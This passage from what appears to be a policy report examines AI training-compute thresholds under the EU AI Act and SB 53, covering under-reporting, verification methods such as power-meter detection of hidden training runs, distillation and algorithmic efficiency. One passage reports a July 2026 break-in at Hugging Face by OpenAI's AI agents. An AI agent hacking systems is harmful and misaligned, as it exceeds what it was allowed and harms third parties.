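Erben and colleagues examined 23 estimates from Epoch AI and found that parameter-based and hardware-based methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Suppose a model's parameter-based estimate is 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and its hardware-based estimate is 1.4 times as high, at 1.26 × 10^25. The geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer could choose its method, it would report 0.9 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. An annex to the report mentions the harmonic mean instead, which would give almost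 the same result, 1.05 × 10^25.

Two estimates are also harder to fake than one. The hardware-based estimate normally includes all the computation the chips performed, so a much lower parameter-based estimate may mean that the developer left out some of the training.

A developer can still under-report compute near the threshold when the two estimates are averaged. If it honestly reports a hardware-based estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 but understates the other as 0.8 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 0.98 × 10^25, just under the threshold. This 1.5-fold gap would not look unusual, since honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. A regulator could use the higher estimate in close cases, but some models below the threshold would then count as above it.

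The developer also supplies both numbers, so comparing them won't expose fraud if it falsifies them consistently. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this check cannot detect outright fraud. Detecting it would require the regulator, or someone the regulator trusts, to have access to the hardware.

R2 is only a recommendation. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider that notifies the Commission must state its estimate and method. The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe a hardware-based and an architecture-based method in an annex. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines show how the Commission interprets the law but are not legally binding.

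### Checks under existing EU law

The Commission has some power to check a reported figure. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, even if the model is below the threshold for systemic risk. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. It could use the energy figures to work out how long the chips ran and make a third estimate of the compute. A provider would then find it harder to keep a false report consistent, but the Commission would still depend on the provider for most of the numbers.

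A regulator could also test the finished model. If it performs much better than its declared compute suggests, the developer may have used more than it reported. This check needs no secret information, and it could reveal models whose developers reported nothing. But a better training method could also explain the result. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, so a developer that reported a third of its real total might look only a year ahead of its competitors. An unusually good result can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the report was false.

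Employees may know about training runs that no document mentions. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches, and SB 53 has its own protections. These protections already have legal force, and whistleblowing needs no new technology. It fails if the few people who know the total compute stay silent, and it may be less effective when they work outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

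### Checks that need outside records

Cloud records would let a regulator compare the compute a developer reports with a figure from another company. A hardware-based estimate from these records gives only an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of the time for experiments or for answering users. The check is also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for records to show they have complied.

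Customer identification could help find runs that developers never declared. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify who their largest customers are, keep records and report high-risk ones. Banks follow similar rules against money laundering. The compute threshold for these checks would change over time to keep covering leading developers without burdening everyone else. Checking who owns each customer would also help detect runs split between related companies. The scheme would miss developers that own their chips. It would also miss customers that stay below the threshold at every cloud company, unless the companies combine their records. The US executive order included a basic version for foreign customers, but the AI Act has no clear equivalent.

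A register of large clusters would cover companies that own their chips. Regulators could build one from public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and mandatory reports. The executive order required reports only for clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster a tenth of that size, running at 40% utilisation, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days without appearing in the register. A register also wouldn't show which of the companies able to train a large model had done so.

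Power meters could reveal whether a cluster is training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering users' questions doesn't produce such a steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding training this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

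Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data rather than measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off a false alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports tests on a real chip, an NVIDIA H200, that measured its electric current and compared it with recordings of the work the operator had declared. This method depends on complete and honest recordings, and the tests covered one chip rather than a full data centre. Either kind of measurement could expose a training run that a company had declared as something else, but a regulator would still need to know how many chips took part and for how long to determine whether the run passed a threshold.

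### Whether developers have done this

Erben and colleagues, Seferis and Fist, and Rahman all discuss how a developer could split or under-report a run to avoid a threshold, but none of them reports a documented case. Rahman thinks the extra cost of spreading training over many small sites makes it unattractive at present. Ball did not expect the leading American companies to try it under the market conditions at the time and worried more about other actors.

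However, the lack of cases is weak evidence that developers comply. Few developers publish their training compute, and a regulator that relies on developers' own figures would probably miss a moderate understatement.

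## Getting the same capability with less training compute

A developer can also stay below a threshold honestly by improving its algorithmic efficiency, so that its methods need less training compute to reach a given level of capability.

### The sceptics' case

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes so quickly that any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed Falcon 180B (2023) with less than a twentieth as many parameters. The gap in training compute is narrower, because Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The parameter-based estimate gives about 7 × 10^23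 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, so better data and methods cut the compute needed for this level of performance by at least a factor of five.

A regulator could handle steady progress of this kind by changing the threshold from time to time. A 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind raises a harder problem: some kinds of training now add far more capability per operation than others. In reasoning training, a type of post-training, the model generates attempts at difficult problems and the developer reinforces the successful ones.

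The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they scored 50% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though this figure is a guess. Training doesn't explain the whole gain, because o1 also used more inference compute for each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

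Counting post-training hardly helps with this. A developer could pre-train a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, add 10% for reasoning training and report 0.99 × 10^25, just under the EU threshold. The extra training would not count under the 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning. A regulator could give more weight to operations used in reasoning training, but nobody knows how much, and the right weight probably depends on the quality of the pre-trained model.

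The problem may shrink if reasoning training becomes a large part of total training compute. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, according to Epoch AI, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Once developers use as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, it will at least add noticeably to the measured total.

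### Distillation

Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss savings from reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more inference compute.

Distillation is the most common way to reuse a model. The developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student needs less training because the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than ordinary text, where the student sees only the token that came next. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models partly by distilling a larger one, Behemoth.

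Suppose a developer trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens and uses Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher. Running the teacher takes about two operations per parameter per token. The table applies Erben and colleagues' rule R1 and the EU's Recital 111.

| Computation | Amount (FLOP) | Rule R1 | EU Recital 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
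| Running the teacher on the training text | 4.1 × 10^24 | Left out | Probably counts, as synthetic data generation |
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 | Left out | Not mentioned |

All the computation behind the student comes to about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the student's official total would be well below 10^25 on either reading. If the teacher graded the student's own answers, R1 would count that work, since the answers depend on the student's current state, but it would still exclude the teacher's original training. Erben and colleagues' reason for excluding reusable data also applies to a teacher, since a teacher can help train any number of models.

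Neither the AI Act's threshold nor SB 53's definition of a frontier model mentions teacher models. The European Commission could still classify a very capable student model as posing systemic risk. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53.

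The omission matters less when one company trains both models, because a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer in California. A company may not be a frontier developer if it trains its student on answers from a competitor's public service.

### Model expansion and inference compute

In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, copies its parameters into a larger one and continues training. The early stages use less compute per token because each token passes through fewer parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used a 40-billion-parameter version for the first 5 trillion tokens, the total would fall to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would save 30% if the final model was just as good. Both stages count under R1 and SB 53, so all of this compute is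 counted as long as the developer reports the earlier stage.

Extra inference compute improves a model's results after training ends. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can produce many answers and have a program pick the best. Software around the model can also let it search the web or run code. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which uses such tools to make Anthropic's Claude a much better programming assistant.

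The developer or user has to pay for this computation again with every answer. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a million tokens of reasoning take at least 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Fifty million answers of that length would use as much compute as a training run at the EU threshold. The expense discourages developers from giving every user that much reasoning, but someone planning a single cyberattack could easily afford it. Training compute doesn't reflect the difference this reasoning makes, but a regulator can detect it by testing the finished product together with the product's tools.

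### Heim and Koessler's expectations in 2024

Heim and Koessler accepted that falling compute requirements were a problem for thresholds, but called the decline natural progress rather than evasion. A developer first has to find a better method, and its competitors can usually adopt that method too. Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had identified some relevant challenges but paid too little attention to thresholds' role as a first filter.

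Heim and Koessler also accepted that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and would leave part of that risk to other rules. Specialised biological models need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose ones, and their abilities depend more on data quality. The US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that made sense, partly because so many developers could reach it.

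They defended the general threshold for two reasons. They thought better post-training was unlikely to let models "skip multiple generations" and match models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some techniques work better on larger models. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

Heim had given a reason for the first expectation in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), written with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown. They argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and let each developer reach a higher level with the money it has (the performance effect). If a new method cuts the compute requirement tenfold, a startup may be able to reproduce last year's best model, while the largest company applies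 the same method to a much bigger run. The largest investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

This is a good argument for watching the companies with the most compute, but a weaker one for a fixed threshold, because the startup's model now falls below the threshold and may be just as dangerous as last year's best one. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s leading models could use about 1,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Better algorithms would make that equivalent to about a million times as much. A model as good as GPT-4 would then need only about a thousandth of the compute GPT-4 did.

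### How fast the requirement has fallen

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many capability tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The time it takes for the compute requirement to fall tenfold is then

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

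or about 15 months. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in 15 months and 10^24 in two and a half years.

Other estimates give very different results. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its analysis includes post-training, unlike the older threefold estimate it uses for comparison.

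| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate for 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60 times | 7 months |

The MIRI figures measure how little training compute someone needs to reach a level of capability that another developer has already reached. A follower can copy published methods or distil an existing model, so the leaders' own progress may be slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, mainly because good data is scarce. A regulator could not safely base an automatic yearly adjustment on any of these numbers.

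Averages may also hide sudden jumps. The study summarised in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* extrapolated efficiency gains to large training runs and attributed 91% of them to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the *Chinchilla* finding about how to balance a model's size against its data. Both save proportionally more compute in larger runs, and small models have gained much less. This supports the idea that big developers benefit most from new methods, but it fits poorly with the expectation of gradual change.

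### Anthropic's disclosure

The clearest evidence from a leading company came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders had assumed, and that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

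How surprising this is depends on what Anthropic counted. The figure includes post-training, according to the clarification that backslashN reports, but it may leave out the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data. If Anthropic distilled some of these models from larger ones, part of the reduction would come from compute it used to train the larger models.

"Most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the company's strongest models would be above California's threshold and its efficient ones below it, much as Heim and Koessler expected. But Anthropic says that some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier when they came out, and California wrote its threshold to cover such models.

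McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for the law's failure to cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Pho (2026) also reported, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the threshold was the reason.

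The expectation that models would not skip generations has held up better than the expectation of gradual change. No leading developer has shown that post-training can replace large-scale pre-training. However, two years of sixfold annual gains reduce the compute needed 36-fold, so a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would need less than 3 × 10^24 in 2026. Researchers may consider that gradual, but the EU has not changed its threshold in that time.

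### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Better algorithms seem to be a reason to lower the threshold, since a dangerous capability now takes less compute. Heim and Koessler also gave reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. More small companies can also cross the threshold as compute gets cheaper, and the performance of AI chips per dollar had been doubling about every 2.1 years.

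Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the AI Act's training compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They interpret the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as relative to the most advanced models, so they think the threshold should rise as those models improve.

The main practical reason to change the present threshold is the number of models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Their median forecast for a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year.

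A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would exempt capable models that were trained efficiently. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, and that run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt. Setting the threshold would also require knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may not want to reveal.

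Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals, although only Anthropic can see the figures behind the comparison.

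David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for more advanced systems, and that large companies could absorb the cost more easily, according to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had warned that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

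The cost of compute partly supports this objection, since many startups could afford the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is weaker. Four days after Sacks spoke, a disclosure by Anthropic showed that some frontier models had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed limit.

According to BestHub, Anthropic's policy framework would cover a model only if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and its developer had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Most startups would therefore be exempt until they grew. A small company that found a much more efficient way to train would also be exempt, however capable its model was. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz,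 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas.
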